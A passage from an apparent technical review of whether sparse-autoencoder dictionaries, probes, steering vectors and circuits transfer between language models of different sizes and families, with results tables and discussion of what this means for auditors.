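These dictionaries are too inaccurate to replace dedicated ones. The Pythia dictionary misses more than half of the variance and raises the larger model's loss from 3.14 to about 5.3.

They are more useful as a starting point. To reach about 90% variance explained on Pythia-160M, training from the transferred dictionary took 30 to 50% less compute than training from scratch. This includes the cost of fitting the maps, which was only about 1% of a full training run, but not the cost of collecting the activations. It also assumes that somebody has already trained the smaller model's dictionary. A full run took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for Pythia-70M and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for Pythia-160M. Even if the transfer halved the second figure, training both dictionaries would cost

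8.2 × 10¹⁶ + 6 × 10¹⁶ = 1.42 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is more than training the larger model's dictionary from scratch. The method therefore suits families with published dictionaries for the smaller models, or those where the larger model is much larger. One side effect is that the new dictionary tends to inherit latents that never activate.

### Which features, probes and steering vectors transfer

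Chen and colleagues also looked at which of the GPT-2 latents transferred well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning, so that a list of fruit might become a list of animals. They classed latents active in every version as structural (for example, one for the last comma in a list) and the rest as semantic. They then compared how much each latent contributed to predicting the next token in the two models.

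The structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A latent for deception would probably count as semantic, so an auditor couldn't assume that it had transferred just because most of the dictionary had. Chen and colleagues also followed a few latents with known functions, such as two that affect the model's confidence in its predictions. The latents kept their functions in the larger model, although one that reduces the activity of an attention head also seemed to increase that of another head.

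Probes did better than whole dictionaries. To use a probe from the smaller model, one maps the larger model's activation down and applies the probe there:

p = σ(w · (Mx_B + m) + c)

A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself, averaged over eight classification tasks. Probes that used only a few SAE latents also transferred on most tasks, but not on those that involved identifying code or languages. Retraining the probe on the same latents in the larger model mostly fixed this.

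Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also report that classifiers built on SAE latents transfer from Gemma 2 2B to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. In their safety-related tasks, these classifiers beat ones built on raw activations, whereas Google DeepMind had found SAEs worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent.

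Steering was much less reliable. Chen and colleagues made vectors that push a Gemma model towards answering in a given language. Each vector is the model's average activation on text in that language minus its average on English text. They then moved the vectors between the two sizes of Gemma 2. The table shows how often the larger model answered in the chosen language.

| Language | With the larger model's own vector | With the smaller model's vector |
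|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Vectors for languages that are common in web text generally transferred better, perhaps because the text used to fit the maps contained more of those languages. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the smaller model's vector worked much better than the larger model's own, so something was probably wrong with how the larger model's vectors were made or applied.

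Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they calculated these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, just after special tokens that were absent from the maps' training data. Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries also worked poorly on special tokens. Researchers have since fitted a map to attach a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to a dictionary for base models. Anyone who fits a map for a chat model should probably include text in that model's chat format.

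## Whether one dictionary can serve models from different families

A map that works between two sizes of Gemma may not work between Gemma and Llama, because models from different families have less in common. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to use one dictionary for unrelated models. The best reconstruct activations almost as well as dictionaries trained for a single model. But the evidence comes mostly from small models, and one group rejected five of nine candidate models before training because their activations didn't match those of a reference model.

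### Mapping a new model onto labelled latents

The approach that takes the least compute is to leave an existing dictionary unchanged and fit one linear map to it. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B as its "concept atlas", and maps layers of GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B onto it.

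Because these models split text into different tokens, Puri and colleagues compared whole passages. For each of 500,000 passages, they recorded the highest value that each atlas latent reached, and the highest value that each neuron (or each number in the residual stream) reached in the new model. If A_c and A_s are the tables of these values, with one row per passage, the map is a matrix T:

choose T to minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², with TTᵀ = I

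The condition TTᵀ = I allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. Each row of T describes one neuron of the new model as a combination of atlas latents. To find a concept, a user picks atlas latents with suitable labels and finds the neurons whose rows are most similar to that selection. The list of similarities also serves as a steering vector. Puri and colleagues compared five ways to make the map and found this one best for both searching and steering.

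Searches for two different concepts can find the same neuron. Suppose the atlas has latents for chess, football and dreams, and the new model has two neurons, with rows (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A search for chess gives the neurons scores of 0.8 and 0, and a search for football gives 0.6 and 0. Both searches find the first neuron, so steering towards chess also steers towards football. Some mixing is hard to avoid when the atlas has 16,000 latents and the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 numbers.

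In one test, the atlas latent for chess led to neurons in all three Llama models that respond to chess commentary. The latent for dreams gave looser matches. In the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the example passage describes someone falling asleep on a plane and includes no dream. The method can point a user to roughly the right neurons, but the user still has to read the passages that activate them.

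Puri and colleagues estimate that reusing an atlas takes between a hundredth and a tenth of the resources needed to interpret a model from scratch. But the new model doesn't get its own sparse dictionary, and the search can't find any concept missing from Gemma's dictionary.

### Early shared dictionaries

The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models from the start. Two early methods for this came from work on image models and on models that combine images with text.

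Universal sparse autoencoders (USAE; Thasarathan et al., 2025) have a separate encoder and decoder for each model but share one set of latents. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the latents, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's own activations from them. Each latent therefore has to represent something similar in every model, or the other decoders couldn't use it.

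SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026), adds up the latent values from all the models and keeps the k largest sums, so that every model uses the same latents on the same input. This ties the models together more closely, but it also makes the dictionary depend on having all of them. Someone studying only one model has to choose its latents without the others, which the dictionary was not trained to do.

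Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to avoid this problem and to allow new models to join later.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE first has to pair activations from models with different tokenisers. Suppose model A splits "interpretability" into "inter" and "pretability", while model B splits it into "interpret" and "ability". The aligner starts with "inter" and "interpret". A's text is shorter, so the aligner adds A's next token to make "interpretability". B's text is now shorter, so the aligner adds "ability" to it. The texts now match, and the aligner pairs the activations at their last tokens. The same procedure works for any number of models.

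Each model m has its own encoder, which turns its activation x_m into values for the shared latents:

a_m = ReLU(E_m(x_m − b_m) + c_m)

The next step is to choose which latents stay active. SharedSAE divides each model's list of values by its length before adding the lists together:

score = Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖

It keeps the 128 latents with the highest scores, out of 32,768, and sets the others to zero. The division matters because typical activation sizes in the four models differ by up to a factor of about a thousand. For example, suppose model A gives three latents the values (4, 3, 0) and model B gives them (300, 0, 400). The plain sum is (304, 3, 400), so the third latent scores highest even though model A doesn't use it. Dividing A's values by 5 and B's by 500 gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), which add up to (1.4, 0.6, 0.8). The first latent, which both models use, now scores highest.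 The division affects only which latents are chosen, and each model keeps its original values for those latents.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines which latents are used for all the models. This prepares the dictionary for later use on one model at a time.

Finally, each model's decoder reconstructs its own activation:

x̂_m = D_m(a_m, with only the chosen latents) + b_m

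The loss has two main parts. The first is the average error of these reconstructions. The second is the average error when each decoder uses another model's latent values, rescaled to the right overall size. This second part pushes a latent towards the same meaning in each model.

Ognev and colleagues removed these components one at a time in a smaller experiment. When they used plain sums, Gemma supplied 93% of the total score and two of the other models supplied almost none. When they left out the steps in which a single model chooses, Gemma's dictionary explained only 16% of the variance on its own, compared with 73% in the full version.

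### Results on four small models

The main experiment used the base models Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which come from four organisations and use four different tokenisers. Ognev and colleagues trained on about 3.9 million matched positions in English educational web pages. They also trained a dedicated SAE for each model and reran the two earlier methods on the same data. The table shows the variance explained when each model chooses its own latents.

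| Model | Dedicated | SharedSAE | USAE | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.760 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.807 | 0.794 | 0.743 | 0.728 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.251 |
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.613 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that the dedicated dictionaries explain. Ognev and colleagues found no published code for USAE, so they reimplemented it, and their scores for it may understate how well it performs.

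The effect on the models' predictions was also small by the usual measure. With a mean activation as the baseline, SharedSAE recovered 95.7% of the cross-entropy, compared with 96.3% for the dedicated SAEs. KL divergence, a stricter measure, compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, and is zero if they are identical. It averaged 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs. The gap was wider for Qwen3, at 0.309 and 0.186, so sharing did make the predictions less accurate to the original model there.

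The models also tended to use the same latents. When the 128 latents for a token were selected separately for each of the four models, about 59 were the same in all four. These shared latents explained 73% of the variance on average. For a typical latent, about 32 of the 50 positions that activated it most strongly in one model were also in the top 50 for another. The figure was about 14 when each model had its own dictionary and the latents were matched after training. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that part of this gap comes from training the dictionaries separately, which reduces the overlap even when both are for the same model.

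More than half of the latents (19,190) were active on fewer than one token in 1,000 in every model. These rare latents contribute little to the averages above, so the averages are a poor measure of how well the rare latents work.

Ognev and colleagues read every model about 85% of the way through its layers. They didn't search for the best depth, and they report that the same method at half depth gave different results for reconstructing one model from another. Later layers may be easier to share because they are closer to the next-token prediction that all the models must make, but an auditor who wants to see how a model reaches a decision may need earlier layers.

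### Do the labels mean the same thing in each model?

Ognev and colleagues used FADE, a set of automatic scores for latent labels, to test whether one label is right for several models. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the label activates the latent. Responsiveness and purity measure how well the latent separates texts with the labelled concept from texts without it. Faithfulness measures whether steering with the latent produces the concept.

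They gave each shared latent one label and kept the labels with a clarity of at least 0.9. Only 10.6% passed, but the rate for the dedicated dictionaries was lower still, between 4.1% and 10.2%, so sharing doesn't really explain the low rate. The good results for the remaining labels therefore describe a small minority of the dictionary.

Among latents whose label was clear in at least one model, clarity averaged 0.85 across all four models, so these labels seem to transfer fairly well. Without that filter, clarity scores correlated at 0.93 between models, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems because labels that are unclear in all four models also raise the correlation. Faithfulness scores correlated at only 0.37.

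The models also use shared latents differently. Ognev and colleagues calculated one score for how clearly each latent reflects the input and another for how clearly it affects the output. Between pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. A correlation of 0.48 means that output scores in one model account for about 23% of the variation in output scores in the other, so a latent that is important in Llama may not be equally important in Gemma. Steering with the same latent often pushed all the models towards the same concept, but latents that detected single tokens never worked for steering.

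They also searched for latents representing 13 kinds of concept from earlier interpretability papers. A latent had to distinguish matched pairs of texts in all four models, and its strongest activations on other text had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic. One of the six latents they report responded to positive or negative evaluations in two languages, making it more abstract than the single-word latents that dominate such dictionaries. But an auditor looking for something like deception couldn't count on finding a suitable latent.

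### Attaching a model the dictionary has never seen

To attach a new model, one freezes SharedSAE and trains only the new model's encoder and decoder. The original models determine the latents for half of the training steps, and the new model determines them for the other half. Ognev and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training on the other three, and then attaching the one left out. On average, the attached models' SAEs explained 97.9% as much variance as their dedicated SAEs did.

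They also tried three models outside the original group and, for two models, a linear alignment like the one in Atlas-Alignment. Each score below is the variance explained as a share of what the dedicated SAE explains.

| New model | SharedSAE attachment | Linear alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (left out of training) | 0.984 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (a hybrid architecture) | 0.972 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.006 | not given |
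| Hunyuan 1.8B | 1.010 | not given |

Qwen3.5-2B is a hard test because most of its layers use a different form of attention from the original models. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct is an easier test because its base model was one of the originals. Reference Feature Atlases, a related method that fits only a new decoder, scored between the two approaches.

The gap between attachment and linear alignment looks large, but attachment also fits far more weights. For Gemma, the new encoder and decoder have

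2 × 1,152 × 32,768 ≈ 75 million weights

which is as many as a dedicated SAE of the same size. A linear map between Gemma's 1,152 numbers and the 2,048 of another model has about 2.4 million in each direction. So attaching a model is much like training a new SAE, with the difference that training pushes each latent to match one that already has a number and a label. It isn't very surprising that the result reconstructs Gemma well. What one saves is mainly the labelling, and only as far as people trust the old labels.

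### Shared and private latents

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) similarly criticizes USAE and SPARC for giving each latent the same index in every model but a different direction in each. The paper's own method uses an encoder and a decoder shared by all the models, plus a private decoder for each model.

A fixed random matrix first brings each model's activations to the same width. The shared encoder then produces a list of latent values z, and a learned gate g, with a number between 0 and 1 for each latent, divides them between the decoders:

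reconstruction = (g × z) D_shared + ((1 − g) × z) D_private

A latent with a gate near 1 uses the shared directions, and one with a gate near 0 uses the private ones. Extra loss terms push the gates towards 0 or 1, reward good reconstruction from the shared part alone, and encourage different models to activate the same shared latents.

Zhu and Luo tested this only on image models, so their results don't show whether the method works equally well for language models. With three models (ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2), the full dictionary explained about 60% of the variance, and its shared part alone explained 54%. The shared part also explained roughly half of the variance for CLIP, which was not used in training. These figures are well below those for SharedSAE, although the models and data are too different for a direct comparison.

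The private part of the dictionary is a good idea for auditing because a feature that only one model has can be what an auditor wants to find. A frozen dictionary made from other models may have no latent for that feature, and the usual scores wouldn't reveal the gap. If the feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance there, missing it would lower the fraction of total variance explained by about 0.000005.

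### One common space for several tools

The Universal Activation Bus is more ambitious, because its aim is to let models share probes and description tools as well as a dictionary. Kim and colleagues translate each model's activations into a common space of 3,072 numbers and then train or run the tools there. For an activation h from model m, the translation is

z = F(A_m N_m(h))

Here N_m puts the model's activations on a standard scale and removes correlations between their coordinates. The adapter A_m is a matrix specific to that model, and F is a small network that all the models share. A second adapter and another shared network map z back into the model's activation space.

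The training texts end at points where every tokeniser has a token boundary, so each model's final activation follows the same text. Training rewards three things: recovering a model's activation from z, predicting other models' activations from it, and giving the same text similar vectors z in different models. Kim and colleagues trained the space on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, using activations from halfway through each model's layers.

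They then froze everything and attached OLMo 2 7B by training only its two adapters. The target for each text was the average of the four original models' vectors. About 10,000 matched positions gave most of the benefit. Given OLMo's vector for a text, the nearest of 3,600 vectors from another model belonged to the same text more than 99% of the time. On a harder collection with many similar texts, this fell to between 61% and 69%.

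However, translating OLMo's activations into the common space and back kept only 73% of their variance, compared with about 98% for the original four models. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 59%. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the common space has 3,072. A larger common space might fix the loss, but its size would have to be chosen before anyone knew which models would be added.

#### The shared dictionary

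Kim and colleagues trained a single SAE with 32,768 latents on vectors from the four original models. Unlike SharedSAE, it has one encoder and one decoder for all four. With 32 latents active per text, two models typically shared about 24, including in pairs with OLMo, which the SAE was not trained on.

The table shows how much each reconstruction increased the cross-entropy, compared with an SAE trained on the same amount of data from that model alone.

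| Model | Loss added, shared dictionary | Loss added, dedicated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.268 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 |
| OLMo 2 7B (attached) | 0.398 | 0.128 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94 to 99% of the dedicated dictionaries' usefulness, but they measure it against setting the activation to zero, a very weak baseline. The shared dictionary adds two to six times as much loss as the dedicated ones. It is probably good enough for a first look at which features a text activates, but less suitable for work that needs accurate reconstruction.

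#### Probes and a borrowed description tool

The probes transferred to OLMo with almost no loss. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, on the four original models together. The probes' average score was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

These tests were probably too easy, though. The toxic examples came from online comments and the non-toxic ones from news articles, so a probe could do well by telling comments from news. The positive and negative examples for several other properties also came from different datasets. The results show that the probes transfer, but not that they detect the properties they are named after.

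Kim and colleagues also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), made for Qwen2.5-7B, that describes activations in words. They attached Qwen2.5-7B to the common space and translated other models' activations into Qwen2.5-7B's activation space so that the NLA could describe them. They trained a simple text classifier on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations to identify which of the nine test sets each text came from. Its accuracy was 95.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, 88.2% to 94.4% for the original four models, and 84.9% for OLMo.

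Almost all of OLMo's extra errors involved sentiment. The classifier recognised only 6% of the texts about sentiment, but at least 86% of those in every other group. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, so the common space contained the information, which must have been lost either in the translation to Qwen2.5-7B or in the description. A user who read only the descriptions would have had no warning that it was missing.

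The descriptions also differ in their details. For one medical text, the NLA described Qwen2.5-7B's activation as about cancer and prevention trials, SmolLM2's as about prostate cancer imaging and therapy, and OLMo's as about a debate over cancer and diet. All three get the general topic right, but a non-specialist could easily take the details literally.

#### Running one model's activation in another

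In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues took an activation from the middle of model A, translated it for model B, and let B's remaining layers predict the next token. The prediction matched B's normal one 72 to 88% of the time, depending on the pair of models. A and B agreed 7 to 27 percentage points less often without translation, so B's remaining layers could evidently use the translated activation.

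However, the prediction was no more likely than before to match A's. When Qwen continued from a Llama activation, for example, the text named the model as Qwen. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues replaced only the activation at the last token, so B kept its own activations for the rest of the text. Still, the result suggests that the translation mostly carries what the text is about and little of what A was going to do next, which may matter more to an auditor.

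### The models that didn't fit

Before training, Kim and colleagues checked whether each candidate model's activations had a linear relationship with those of Llama 3.2 3B. They fitted a linear map on 40,000 matched positions, applied it to 4,096 new ones, and counted how often the nearest Llama activation belonged to the same text. They kept only models that scored above 50% for the main experiments.

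| Candidate | Matched correctly | Used |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Yes |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Yes |
| OLMo 2 7B | 98.9% | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Yes |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | No |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | No |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | No |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | No |

No model fell between 5% and 90%, and using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama produced the same two groups. The good results above therefore all come from models that had already passed a test of fit. Ten more models joined successfully later, but they all came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, which the common space already included. For a model from a new family, the best estimate from this table is that attachment works a little less than half the time. The check takes little compute and needs no labels, so a tool could run it automatically and stop if the model fails.

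Kim and colleagues don't explain why the five models failed. They may have failed because their tokenisers split text differently, a possibility suggested by results in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026). Gorbett and Jana mapped the final activations of one model to those of another and used the second model's output layer to turn them into text. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the quality of the text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenisers put the same token at the same position. Pairs that produced good text agreed on at least 67% of tokens, and pairs that failed agreed on at most 24%. Gemma agreed with models from other families on less than 23% of tokens, and its pairings with them failed.

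Tokenisers may well explain some of the failures in Kim and colleagues' test, but I don't think this evidence settles the question. The pairs fall into two groups with a wide gap between them, so any other difference between the groups would also correlate with the quality of the text. A final activation also has to encode the next token in the model's own vocabulary, which makes the tokeniser especially important there. But Kim and colleagues worked at half depth and used only texts that ended at a token boundary in all the original models.

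Failure also depends on the pair of models and on the method. Gorbett and Jana got good text when they mapped Mistral-Nemo to Apertus, the model that did worst in the table. Linear alignment did poorly on Gemma 3 1B, but the model joined SharedSAE without trouble once it had its own full encoder and decoder. Some models also produce a few extremely large activations, which may cause failures because they can dominate a linear fit. Ognev and colleagues worked at a layer where none of their four models had any. It would be useful to repeat the test on the rejected models at other layers, with these activations removed.

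#### Middle layers and fine detail

Researchers also disagree about whether unrelated models match before their last few layers. Gorbett and Jana tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and got no correct answers from mapped activations until the final two layers. They conclude that the models share the form of their output but not their reasoning. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five models from four organisations. Rotations alone matched the models' final activations well enough to find the right text 91 to 93% of the time, but didn't work in the middle layers or for mathematical and logical notation.

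Kim and colleagues' results at half depth seem to contradict this, since they include models from the Qwen and Llama families. The difference may come from the test. Gorbett and Jana turned the mapped activations into text with the second model's output layer, which normally takes activations from the end of the network. Kim and colleagues put theirs back in the middle of the network and ran the remaining layers. Chen and colleagues had also joined models halfway through with some success, though only within a family. So middle layers can match in at least some pairs of models, but a match can't be assumed for every pair.

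Even when two models match, they may agree mostly on broad topics. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models near their final layers by measuring which sentences each one represents as similar. Over all pairs of sentences, the models' distances correlated at about 0.53. For close neighbours only (the nearest 0.5%), the correlation fell to about 0.10. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' matching test, where results dropped on similar texts. It also suggests that a linear map will tend to transfer a latent for medicine more reliably than one for a particular kind of medical error.

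### Does the training create the agreement?

SPARC shows that shared dictionaries can find common features because their training forces them to. Most of the apparent agreement between its four models came from selecting latents jointly. A typical latent had 34 of its 50 strongest positions in common between two models when latents were selected jointly for all four, but none when they were selected separately for each model.

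SharedSAE does much better on this test, with an overlap of 33.5 for joint choice and 31.5 for separate choice. But its loss rewards decoders for working with other models' latents. In the smaller experiment, removing that reward reduced the correlation between models' latent values from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap from 20 to 10. So the training creates some of the agreement, though apparently not all of it.

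Ognev and colleagues reply that held-out models avoid the problem because they had no influence on the dictionary. Once attached, these models agreed with the original ones as closely as if they had been included from the start, with a typical correlation of 0.785 in both cases. This is good evidence that the latents aren't specific to the original models.

It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the new model's encoder is still trained to match the latents selected from the original models' activations. Success shows that the new model's activations contain enough information to predict those latents on new text, but the model may not use that information in the same way, or at all. For instance, any model that processes English has to represent the last word, so an encoder with millions of weights could learn to recognise "United" from almost any model's activations.

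OLMo's results on the Universal Activation Bus are somewhat stronger evidence on this point. Its adapters learned to match an average vector rather than the latents themselves, and Kim and colleagues left OLMo out of the SAE's training. OLMo still shared as many latents with the other models as they shared with each other. But it had already passed the compatibility check, so this was not a test on an arbitrary model.

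A simple control would be to attach a model with random weights. If it agreed with the others nearly as well as a trained model does, most of the agreement would come from the text itself. This is a realistic worry because dictionaries for random networks can get good label scores.

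## Whether the same circuits appear in different models

Two models can share a dictionary and still do different things with the features in it. To find out, one has to compare circuits, and someone who calls a circuit "universal" may be making any of three claims:

- The same algorithm recurs, so both models solve the task through the same steps.
- Parts with the same roles recur. Both models contain, for instance, an attention head that looks for earlier copies of the current token.
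- The location carries over, so someone who has found the circuit in one model can point to it in another without a new search.

A non-specialist would gain most if circuits appeared in the same place in different models, but there is little reason to expect this. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two models have the same design and training data, nothing makes the first head in layer 3 do the same job in both. Trott suggests comparing circuits by their function, their position, when they appear in training, how their parts connect, and which region of weight space they occupy, but considers only function strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same.

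### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best evidence that the same circuits appear in different models. To continue a repeated sequence, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In a text that contains A B and later A again, the previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position also records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to B's position because it records a preceding A, and predicts B.

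Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in many models in 2022. According to Trott, induction heads in different models also tend to sit at similar relative depths, develop similarly during training, and work with the same kind of partner head. Their function is simple and helps any model that predicts text, because text often repeats itself. Every model is therefore likely to learn them, which makes them a poor guide to whether circuits for rarer or more complicated behaviour also recur across models.

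Trott tested the other half of the circuit, the previous-token heads, in nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The score for a head is the average share of attention that each token pays to the one before it:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n

Here A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. In all four model sizes, the highest-scoring head began to specialise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they seem, since any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

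The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the random seed. So someone who knows the induction circuit from one model can expect to find it in another, but still has to test the heads to learn which ones belong to it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

### The same algorithm with different heads

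*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed whole circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the four tasks was indirect object identification, where the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

They found each circuit by estimating how much corrupting each connection between the model's parts would change its performance. Corrupting a connection means replacing its value with the value from a prompt that has a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections were corrupted.

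The resulting algorithm has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John", the subject of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads separately lower the probability of the repeated name.

Individual attention heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model continued to solve the task.

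To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and measured the drop in score. They compared this with the drop from disabling every part that could have influenced the same step. For example, if disabling the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the score by 1.2 and disabling all earlier inputs lowers it by 2, the S-inhibition heads account for 60% of the effect. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these percentages stayed fairly stable through training. They were generally above 50%, and were above 70% for the last step.

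This is good evidence that both the algorithm and the types of heads recur within a model family. However, the larger models used duplicate-token heads and the 160-million-parameter model did not. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Copy suppression heads improve Pythia's performance on this task, but they worsened performance in the original circuit, which other researchers found in GPT-2 small. An analyst who assumed that these heads play the same role in Pythia as in GPT-2 small would get the sign of their effect wrong.

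The study doesn't support reusing a circuit's location, because Tigges and colleagues searched for the circuit again in every model. They could reuse a description of the algorithm and a test for each kind of head. All the models also came from one family with the same training data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

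### An early test on a large model

Most detailed circuit work before *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study led by Lieberum, had used small models, and it was unclear whether the methods would work on large ones. The study tested them on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. It examined how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the text of that answer.

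The standard methods still worked. The researchers measured how much each part contributed to the output, looked at where heads attended, and swapped activations between prompts. This identified a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affected the answer. Some of these "correct letter" heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as the third item.

With the usual labels, the third item is always C, so an explanation based on list position predicts the same behaviour as one based on the letter itself. The researchers separated the two by using random labels and found that list position only partly explained what the heads did. Tools from small models could locate the important parts of a much larger one, but a plausible account of those parts failed to cover slightly different inputs. A non-specialist who tested the account only on ordinary multiple-choice questions would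 have missed the problem.

### Recurrence without attention heads

Pythia and Chinchilla are both transformers. Looking for the same circuit in a model with a different architecture is a harder test. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, which has no attention heads. Mamba processes text in order, updating a running state at each token, and uses a short convolution to mix information from neighbouring tokens. The two models share a tokeniser and training data.

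Wang and colleagues first trained dictionaries with 24,576 latents at every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the most correlated latent anywhere in Mamba. The table shows the controls they included, which are necessary for such comparisons.

| Compared with the Pythia dictionaries | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
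| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the mismatch therefore comes from training the dictionaries and models separately, and the change of architecture adds little. But Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each latent had twice as many possible matches, which may have raised the last score slightly. The pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly latents for single tokens.

They then looked for the induction circuit in Mamba by changing a token in the prompt and swapping the resulting activations into the original run one path at a time. The running state in layer 17 mattered most. When the text contains the tokens A B, Mamba's convolution combines them and writes them into the state. When A appears again, the model uses the state to retrieve B. This is the same algorithm as in a transformer, with a convolution in place of the previous-token head and a running state in place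 of the induction head.

One difference is that Mamba writes the pair into its state one token late, at the token after B. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they saw early signs of the same delay in the task with John and Mary. They call the similarity between the circuits qualitative because they had no measure of it. The result still shows that different models can use the same algorithm with different components. A scanner that looked for induction heads would find none in Mamba, and one that inspected only B's position would miss the step where Mamba stores the pair.

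### Different solutions from different seeds

Small networks trained on arithmetic provide the clearest evidence against a fixed set of circuits. A useful example is addition modulo p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. Given the numbers a and b, a network can score every possible answer c with

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

where k is a whole number called the frequency. If p is prime, any k from 1 to p − 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer less. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 1. With k = 1, the closest wrong answers are 0 and 2, with scores of about 0.62. With k = 2, the closest are 4 and 5, also with about 0.62. Both frequencies solve the problem, so nothing in the task determines which one a network should learn.

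In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that learn operations of this kind, including some more complicated than addition. They found that every network learned algorithms from the same family, but which ones it learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. In the example above, one network might represent cos(2πa/7) and another cos(4πa/7). Someone searching the second network for the first one's features would not find them, even though a single formula describes both networks.

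This is a serious problem for the idea of a complete catalogue of circuits. These arithmetic tasks were designed to have many equally good solutions, and ordinary language may have fewer, so the problem may be smaller there. But nobody has listed the possible algorithms for a behaviour like deception, as researchers have for modular addition, so an auditor couldn't search for each one in turn.

### Code models agree on some things and not others

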